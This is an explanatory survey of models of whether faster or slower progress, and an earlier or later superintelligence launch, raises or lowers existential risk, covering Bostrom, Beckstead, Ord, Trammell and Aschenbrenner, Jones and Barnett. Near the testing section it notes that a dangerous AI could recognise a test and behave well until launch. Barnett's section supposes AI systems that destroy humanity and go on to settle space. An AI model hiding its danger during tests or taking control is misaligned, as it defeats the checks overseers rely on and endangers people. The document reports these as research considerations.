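Delaying by a year would put about three galaxies out of reach, which is a vast loss by ordinary standards but only about one part in five billion of the total. A year of waiting would therefore be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of surviving to the launch by the same proportion. By this measure, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would justify a delay of about five million years. These estimates assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

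According to a reference entry called *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom's title referred to the loss from settling space late, but many writers now use the phrase differently, usually for the loss from never settling space or settling it badly. Someone who reads that extinction would be an astronomical waste could easily take this as a reason to hurry.

### Beckstead on speed and trajectory

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, draws a general distinction between speeding up development and changing its trajectory. Speeding up development moves the world along its existing path more quickly, as an advancement does in Ord's scheme, while a trajectory change alters the path. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so his work mainly made electric light available sooner. The United States Constitution, by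 contrast, came from a particular group of men who could have written something quite different, and it has been difficult to change since.

Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme case of a trajectory change. To compare it with speeding up progress, Beckstead assumed that humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, a 1 percent chance of going on to survive for 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least 10 billion years, so reducing extinction risk by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. He thought people could realistically speed up technological and moral progress by a few decades at best.

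Bostrom's practical rule is to minimise existential risk, but Beckstead considers this too narrow. A small, lasting improvement in social norms might make the whole future a thousandth better without preventing any disaster, and could be much easier to bring about. He therefore recommends looking for positive trajectory changes in general. These may be hard to find in advance, though. One of his own examples is the long-run influence of Jesus, which nobody could have predicted.

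Speed can also change the trajectory. In a rough calculation, Beckstead supposes that over the next century there is a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. If humanity got through the same period of development in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war between major powers might fall by a hundredth. Extinction risk would then fall by one in 100 million, which adds 100 expected years to a future of 10 billion and is worth far more than the year gained. Beckstead accepts that someone else's calculation might show a loss of 100 years instead, but he thinks the effects on risk are unlikely to cancel out.

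### Skipped risk and fragile progress

Beckstead's calculation suggests a reply to the pessimistic half of Ord's result. The simple model compares two histories, each with a known end. If we allow for chance, a civilisation that jumps ahead by a year might skip the danger it would have faced in that year. Ord grants that this could make an advancement good even if all later dangers come a year sooner. In the illustrative future, the skipped year is worth 1 and the whole future 60,000, so the advancement is good on balance if it avoids more than a 1 in 60,000 chance of extinction.

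Faster progress reduces the risk from dangers that last as long as a civilisation stays at some stage of development, such as a standoff between nuclear powers. It doesn't help if the danger lies in an invention itself, because reaching a weapon sooner doesn't make it safer. Researchers use hazard-rate models, which assign a probability of catastrophe to each year or stage, to estimate which effect is larger.

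Progress could also protect humanity from natural disasters, for example by giving it defences against asteroids a year earlier. Ord answers in the Forethought paper that there is little natural risk to remove, while progress seems to have created larger risks. He uses the fossil record to put the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century. Removing a year of that risk would be worth at most 0.6 in the example, which is less than the year lost. It would be worth up to 6 in a future ten times as long, so the argument from natural disasters gets stronger the longer humanity could otherwise expect to survive.

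Another defence of progress is that it is fragile. Societies that stop advancing may start to decline, so staying at today's level may not be possible. Forethought's paper does not refute this argument. If humanity stayed at a value of 1 for 10,000 years, its future would be worth 10,000. A future that kept the average of 6 but lasted only 2,000 years would be worth 12,000, so progress could be better than stagnation even if it made history a fifth as long. But a society that is already advancing steadily could accept this argument for continued progress without wanting to advance faster.

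### Effects that fade

The table treats every change as lasting until the end of history, but most effects might fade within a few centuries, as other events swamp them or other people make the same discoveries. Ord estimates that an advancement that wears off is worth about (E − P) × d, where E is the value per year when the effect disappears. In the example, a one-year lead that lasted a century would be worth only 0.2 if value per year had risen from 1 to 1.2 by then. Humanity would still end on its original date, so the distinction between fixed and moving ends would no longer matter.

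Other changes would lose far more of their value. A 1 percent enhancement that disappeared after a century would be worth about 1 instead of 600. Whether speed or better values are worth more therefore depends heavily on which effects last, and the case for better values needs some reason to expect them to survive.

Although extinction is permanent, preventing it can bring only a temporary benefit. If later dangers would probably destroy humanity within about a century anyway, cutting today's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth roughly 0.1 instead of 60. The great importance that Bostrom and Beckstead attach to reducing risk therefore depends on the hopeful assumption that humanity has a good enough chance of eventually becoming much safer.

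### What the curve leaves out

The worth of the future is its average value multiplied by its length, so raising either one can improve it. William MacAskill, commenting on Ord's framework in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, objects that the term "existential risk" doesn't distinguish between the two. Extending humanity's survival is less important if the future would be bad on balance, or if some other civilisation would make equally good use of the same resources. If the average year in the example were worth −6, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would do 60 units of harm. Raising the average is less important if nearly every civilisation that survives will end up with good values.

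Another commenter asked why the curve covers humanity instead of all sentient beings. Ord replied that he wants animals to count in moral choices, but that the analysis is simpler if the curve measures only what human choices affect and falls to zero when humanity dies out. Including animals could reverse some of the results. Suppose that the suffering in factory farms makes the present year worth −1 instead of 1. A one-year advancement would then be worth +11 with a fixed end and +1 with a moving one, because humanity would skip a bad year, a reason for speed that the usual advocates of progress would be unlikely to give.

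The framework also covers only value. If people have a right to be consulted before a company transforms their society, for example, violating that right could be wrong even if the area under the curve increased.

In practice, nobody can move all of progress forward together. If a company builds a powerful AI system a year early, courts, regulators and safety researchers don't also gain a year's experience, so the change isn't an advancement in Ord's sense. Ord thinks that efforts to speed up progress could compete with reducing existential risk only through such uneven effects, for instance by bringing forward defensive technologies, collective wisdom or better values. But crediting these protective parts separately makes advancing the rest look worse. If advancing everything by a year were worth −1, and advancing only the protective parts were worth +3, then advancing the rest would be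 worth −4, assuming that the effects simply add up. Proposals to change the order in which technologies arrive depend on whether anyone can separate the two groups in practice.

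## Does faster growth shorten a dangerous period or deepen it?

Some dangers last as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, while several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to fire, every year brings some chance of nuclear war. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this a state risk. Other dangers come once, when the world passes from one condition to another. Bostrom calls these step risks, and Ord calls them transition risks. Launching the first superintelligent AI could be one. Another could be inventing a weapon that destroys humanity soon afterwards, which Ord classes as an endogenous end.

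Faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the exposure. If a standoff between nuclear powers carries a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe a year and lasts a century, the total risk is about 18 percent. If faster progress ends the standoff after 50 years, the risk is just under 10 percent. Delay may help with a transition risk by giving people time to make the transition safer.

AI probably carries both kinds of risk. Gan adds up the hazard of AI development over capability levels instead of dates:

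H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is the capability of the best AI, h(F) is the monthly hazard of having AI of that capability in the world, and t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability. k(F) is the hazard of each unit of capability gained. The total hazard, H, is the integral of h(F)t′(F) over F plus the integral of k(F), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower development increases the first integral and leaves the second unchanged, so a slowdown in which nobody learned anything about safety would make catastrophe more likely. Delay lowers the total hazard only if people use the time to make AI safer.

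### How long to wait before a dangerous launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a minimal model of this trade-off to Binder (2021). Humanity faces a background extinction hazard of h a year until it launches a superintelligent AI. A launch today would cause extinction with probability p, and this risk falls at a rate of s a year as safety research advances. A successful launch ends all the danger. If humanity launches after T years, its chance of survival is:

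W(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − p × e^(−sT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best moment:

p × e^(−sT) = h / (h + s), so T = (1/s) × ln(p × (h + s) / h)

Humanity should wait until the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + s), or launch at once if the risk is already lower. In the table, p is 20 percent, so an immediate launch would give an 80 percent chance of survival.

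| Background hazard a year (h) | Rate at which launch risk falls (s) | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | none | 80% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 5 years | 99% |

If the background hazard is ten times as high, the best wait falls from 30 years to 8, and most of the benefit of waiting disappears. The best wait is also short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. If safety research is slow and the background hazard is high, waiting isn't worthwhile.

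The right value of h depends on whose survival counts. A government might lose a war that humanity as a whole survives, so it could reasonably set h at 1 percent even if the value for humanity is 0.1 percent. It would then launch after 8 years, at a risk of 9 percent, and humanity's chance of survival would be about 90 percent instead of 96 percent.

The model also assumes that a successful launch removes the whole background hazard. If it removed only half, then only that half would count as h, and the best wait in the first row would rise to 37 years. A background hazard that grew over time, for instance as more people learned to engineer viruses, would favour an earlier launch. The model includes only one launcher, so it leaves out the risk that a rival goes first. It also assumes that launch risk falls as time passes. Whether waiting produces safety at all is an empirical question, and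 researchers may need more capable AI to study before they can make much progress. The model counts only humanity's survival, so deaths during a 30-year wait don't affect the answer. Bostrom's own model does count them, and it usually favours much shorter waits.

Gan applies similar reasoning to a laboratory that can pause during the development from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI. A month's pause reduces total hazard by roughly m × A − w, where m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces all later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard during the paused month itself. The AI Futures Project's figures imply a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, or a total hazard of 1.386. With m fitted to the same group's judgements, a month's pause at the start reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of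 catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72. From about month 16 of the 18 months, a pause increases total hazard, because the AI already in use is dangerous and little hazard remains ahead.

Many people would put the overall risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If every hazard is scaled down equally, A and w shrink in the same proportion, so a pause would save less but would stop being worthwhile at the same point.

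### Less time at each level of technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most detailed case that growth itself reduces risk. In its simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. The risk in any stretch of progress is then the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years it takes, so moving through it twice as fast halves the risk.

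In this model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, and acceleration improves that chance. Otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. Permanent stagnation also leads to catastrophe unless the present hazard is zero. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help much, even if that year was safer than today, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

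This argument requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), that improves only with the passage of time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI could resemble this example if laws and safety research took a fixed number of years no matter how fast capabilities improved.

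### Why richer societies might be safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people had mostly asserted, without defending it, that today's dangers are temporary. They defend the claim by arguing that safety is a luxury. Someone who can barely afford food gains a lot from extra consumption, while a rich person gains little from it and has more to lose by dying.

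In the fuller model, A is the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses the share x that it does consume. The rest goes on safety, including the income lost when governments ban risky products. The hazard is:

δ = c × A^α × x^β

Here c sets the overall scale, α measures how much more dangerous advanced technology is, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce the danger. Early on, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption to safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that first rises and then falls as countries get richer.

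In an illustrative case with α = 1, β = 2, technology growth of 2 percent a year and a hazard today of about 0.1 percent a year, the hazard keeps rising for roughly 25 years and then declines, eventually by 0.4 percent a year. Consumption still grows in the long run, but only by 0.8 percent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap forward would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

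That is a modest gain from moving the whole world ten years ahead. If safety research or international agreements didn't advance as well, and this added one percentage point of risk, the change would do more harm than good.

The result depends on two conditions on the parameters. The first is that β exceeds α, which means that a society could reduce the hazard by keeping its consumption constant and spending all its new wealth on safety. If that wouldn't reduce the hazard, catastrophe is unavoidable at any speed of growth unless consumption falls to zero.

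The second concerns how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never rise above a ceiling. The planner balances the wellbeing from consuming 1 percent more against the expected loss from the extra danger. When γ is above 1, that gain in wellbeing shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so the planner accepts less and less danger. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which is in line with common estimates in macroeconomics.

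### If safety policy is poor

The planner in this model discounts the future at an ordinary rate and needs no special concern for distant generations, but chooses the best policy at every moment. Real governments may fall far short of that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates the total sacrifice because it omits the cost of regulation and of efforts aimed at smaller disasters. They also note that Shulman and Thornley (2024) judge current policy far from optimal even for a government that discounts the future.

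Rivalry between countries could stop wealth from making the world safer. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an earlier version of the model, objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. The model has a single planner, so it leaves out this pressure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but argue that it would have to be bad enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich sooner.

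Another commenter, in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, pointed out that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose that staying at today's technology carries a risk of 0.01 percent a year, while growth means passing through a peak with a 50 percent risk and then being permanently safe. Humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years is 90 percent with stagnation and 50 percent with growth. Over 10,000 years, the chance with stagnation falls to 37 percent, while the chance with growth stays at 50 percent. People who agree about the risks could therefore still disagree about the choice, depending on how much weight they give the distant future.

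### If the danger lies in each discovery

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let the hazard depend on how fast technology is changing, by multiplying it by the rate of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Without any policy response, doubling the speed through a given stretch of progress multiplies its total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 0.5, the risk falls by about 30 percent. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, because each discovery carries the same risk whenever it comes. If ζ is 2, the risk doubles. Values above 1 would make sense if many new systems arriving at once overwhelmed the people who check them.

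An optimal planner would respond to faster and more dangerous progress by spending more on safety. Once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration reduces total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for β = 2 and γ = 1.5. This high threshold depends on the assumption that one safety effort can protect against several dangers at once. Testing a city's wastewater for new viruses works that way because it costs the same however many laboratories are running experiments, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula gives too much weight to shared protections like wastewater testing and that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

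In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimises total risk and conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate is above zero whenever existing technology poses any danger, but it can have a limit if discoveries become disproportionately dangerous as the pace rises.

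A positive rate can still be slower than today's. Let v be the speed of progress relative to the present, and suppose that the yearly hazard is 0.1 percent from existing dangers plus 0.4 × v² percent from new discoveries. The progress that now takes a year would take 1/v years, so its total risk in percent is:

0.1/v + 0.4 × v

At today's speed, the total risk is 0.5 percent. It falls to a minimum of 0.4 percent at half that speed, but is more than 1 percent at a tenth of it. If existing dangers instead accounted for 0.4 percent and discoveries for 0.1 percent, the best speed would be double today's. Both versions fit the conclusion that the best growth rate is positive, but the first favors slowing down and the second favors speeding up.

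### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster growth increases the risk of extinction, people might accept some of that risk for the benefits of growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People should then use the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life starts out worth about six times a year's consumption.

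How long it takes to reach the target ratio of 10 depends on γ. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, a 57 percent increase is enough, and people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the target ratio falls to 5, and the average American shouldn't use the AI at all.

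A poorer person might disagree. With γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and would gain from using the AI for about five years even at the higher risk.

Jones then considers a single gamble, in which adopting AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The discount rate is 1 percent after allowing for births. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under these assumptions.

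| What successful AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, even unlimited consumption is worth only a small risk. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, because they don't lose value as people get richer. Future wellbeing in the model is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving mortality lowers that sum from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which by itself justifies a risk of about 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent.

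The same formula can also include the state risk that Jones leaves out. If AI also removed a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that would justify accepting roughly another 5 percent risk, with consumption and mortality otherwise unchanged.

Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, unlimited consumption and a discount rate of −0.45 percent after births, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but rises from 30 percent to 91 percent if mortality halves. The 91 percent figure is partly due to the assumption of a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

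In these figures, a 10 percent chance of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The model also has no option to wait until AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause, and a correction to the code in August 2025 revealed that pausing is optimal in some cases that the original results had missed. Jones has since studied how much to spend on reducing the risk. The usual American value of about $10 million for a life implies that a person would give up around $100,000, or two and a half years' consumption, to avoid a 1 percent chance of death.

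### The quantities that decide the answer

Jones's results depend heavily on γ and mortality, which determine how much risk is worth accepting. Whether speed raises or lowers the risk itself depends first on how dangerous the present is compared with the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their 0.1 percent a year from the economist Nicholas Stern. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI.

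The next quantity, s, is how much safer a year of waiting makes the launch. In Binder's model, waiting at least a little reduces total risk if s is greater than h × (1 − p)/p.

| Launch risk today | Safety progress needed if h = 0.1% a year | Safety progress needed if h = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% a year | 4% a year |
| 5% | 1.9% a year | 19% a year |
| 1% | 9.9% a year | 99% a year |

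Someone who thinks that launching AI carries a 20 percent risk and the rest of the world a 0.1 percent yearly risk can favour a delay even with very little confidence in safety research. If they thought both risks were 1 percent, the launch risk would have to fall by more than 60 percent in a year to justify a delay.

For technology as a whole, the answer also depends on how much pace affects the danger of each discovery (ζ) and on how much governments spend on safety as their countries get richer. Economists can study the second through past spending on health, pollution and accidents, although none of these involved a race to build the dangerous technology first. There is much less evidence about safety progress in AI. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

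## How strong is the case for speed if only people alive today count?

In Binder's model, a 30-year wait for safer AI exposes humanity to only about a 3 percent chance of extinction, but roughly two billion people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Those deaths matter a great deal on the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people. Future generations who are never born lose nothing, because they never exist. Death in an AI catastrophe is then the same kind of loss as death from cancer, and lives can be lost through waiting as well as through a failed AI launch.

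The view isn't necessarily selfish, since it asks people to care about everyone alive. Some of its supporters think that helping existing people is altruistic in a way that creating additional happy people is not.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares AI development to a heart patient's decision about bypass surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but without surgery the disease will probably kill them. Some critics of AI development instead compare it to Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play stays safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligent AI could find cures for all diseases and treatments for ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die without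 superintelligent AI.

He estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching superintelligence now kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds. It increases life expectancy if:

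(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. More generally, launching now is better than never launching if:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent if quality of life stayed the same and 93 percent if life became ten times as good.

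The threshold is so high partly because the only alternative considered is never launching. If launching later is an option, the decision also depends on how much safer waiting would make it, just as a patient who could delay an operation would want to know how much safer it would be next year.

### How long to wait

Under Binder's formula, the 30-year wait is best when the background hazard is a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. If the hazard is instead an individual's yearly chance of dying, which is 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, then with the same 10 percent rate of safety progress, the launch risk only has to fall to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.1), or 20 percent. The risk in that example starts at 20 percent, so the best wait is zero.

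At a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, fewer than half of the people alive today would live to see a launch in 30 years. Waiting that long would improve humanity's chance of survival but lower a given person's chance of being alive afterwards from 80 percent to about 47 percent.

Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live while they wait and the deaths that continue after a successful launch:

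T = (1/s) × ln(p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the risk of launching today, and s is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The table gives the best waiting time for different values of p.

| Yearly safety progress | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
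| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Bostrom originally misprinted the 31 years as 14.3. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum, found the error when recalculating his results.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent. If it falls by 1 percent of its value each year, a year's wait lowers it only to 49.5 percent. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch, so waiting lowers overall survival by about 1.25 percentage points and raises it by only 0.5. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the first year lowers it by five points, and waiting stays worthwhile until the risk is about 19 percent. If it falls by 90 percent a year,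 it drops to about 1 percent in under two years, and waiting longer gains little. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives the longest wait, just under ten years, when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

However, a constant death rate of 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten. At a death rate of 0.8 percent, the best wait for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter because the death rate rises as people age, but it would still be years.

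### Discounting, quality of life and caution

The basic model treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to the next one. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, compared with 97 percent without discounting. Discounting, though usually a sign of impatience, favours delay here because most of the benefit is centuries away while the danger is immediate.

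A higher discount rate can shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it if AI also makes life better. At a 50 percent risk and 10 percent safety progress, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the quality of life stays the same. If life would be twice as good after a successful launch, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

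Even an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify launching immediately. With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 34 percent, because it improves the chance of ever getting that life.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this caution by valuing x years of life at x^0.74, based on studies of how people value longer lives. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. Each row of the next table adds one assumption to the row above.

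| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | no wait | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | no wait | no wait | 6.7 years |
| Caution about gambles | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Even with all these assumptions, the risk at the best launch time is still 18, 48 and 21 percent respectively. The result in the middle column is very unstable. If safety research is slow, an ordinary disagreement about discounting can change the best choice from launching now to waiting for a generation.

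### Moving quickly and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could experiment on the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore divides the time before launch into a phase when nobody has AGI and a phase when a developer has it but hasn't yet deployed it widely.

In one schedule that Bostrom uses for illustration, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. A 20 percent risk would fall to about 14 percent after 0.3 years, 10 percent after 1.3 years and 8 percent after 6.3 years. Most of the benefit comes early, so the best pause is usually short. If the developer already had AGI, the best pause would last 0.3 years for a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3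 years for 80 percent or more. Each of these pauses ends when Bostrom assumes that progress slows, so their lengths largely reflect the schedule he chose.

He also considers a case in which people could shorten the first phase. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, safety research would reduce the risk by 5 percent a year in the meantime, and launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. The best plan in his model, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch.

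His figures also imply how the fast plan compares with taking the full 20 years and then pausing for 11 months:

| | Fast plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| Launch risk | 26% | 10% |
| Humanity's chance of surviving the launch | 74% | 90% |
| Chance that a person alive today lives past the launch | 72% | 53% |

The fast plan is better for the people alive today and worse for humanity as a whole. Bostrom doubts that anyone could change the first phase much, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

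### Testing before launch

So far, the model has assumed that the developer knows the launch risk exactly. In another version, the developer knows only that the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth, and the probability that it fails equals its true risk at that moment. Just before the first test, the developer's estimate of the risk, averaged over the seven possibilities, is 40 percent. It falls to about 24 percent if the system passes and rises to about 64 percent if it fails.

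The best policy is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. With the schedule above and AGI already available, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 23 to 21 percent. If the five-year stage has 10 percent progress instead of 5, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent, because developers no longer hold back systems that seem safe. In both cases, testing makes people better off on average, by less than 4 percent.

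Bostrom notes that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will act on the results. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones, but a system that recognised a test could behave well until its launch.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date for the average person may suit few people, because the best wait depends on how long someone expects to live. If the launch risk is 50 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the basic formula gives a best wait of about 4 months for someone who expects to live another 10 years and nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. At a 20 percent risk, the first person should want no wait and the second about 4 years.

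People who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

Someone might object that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, so the priority should be preventing early deaths. This would favour waiting, because a launch endangers the young. Bostrom answers that people undervalue extra years because they associate old age with illness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value another year of life, but not of how much anyone would value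 a thousand more years.

Caring about relatives may not change the best date much, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want to hurry to help their grandparents.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett supports faster AI development mainly because of what it could do for people alive today. He doesn't dismiss future generations, but he argues that the usual appeal to them fails. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues for putting safety before speed, and Barnett accepts that argument when the danger is an asteroid that would leave the Earth lifeless. But he expects that AI systems that destroyed humanity would survive, build a civilisation and settle other stars. He thinks human extinction would then be a disaster for the eight billion people killed, but wouldn't leave the cosmos empty.

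Some critics reply that AI systems would lack consciousness, so their civilisation would have no value. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains could produce consciousness. He says critics would also have to show that delay permanently changes the future, since delay might only postpone the same transfer of control.

His second argument is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years, and few people would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would benefit the distant future. Barnett thinks AI policy should likewise depend mostly on foreseeable effects, such as better medicine and greater prosperity. He also argues that AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also cure ageing, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should expect enormous benefits as well.

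Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it reduced extinction risk by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die whom AI might have saved. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years. His conclusion holds with either figure, because one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. If AI would have prevented every ordinary death, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 points to break even.

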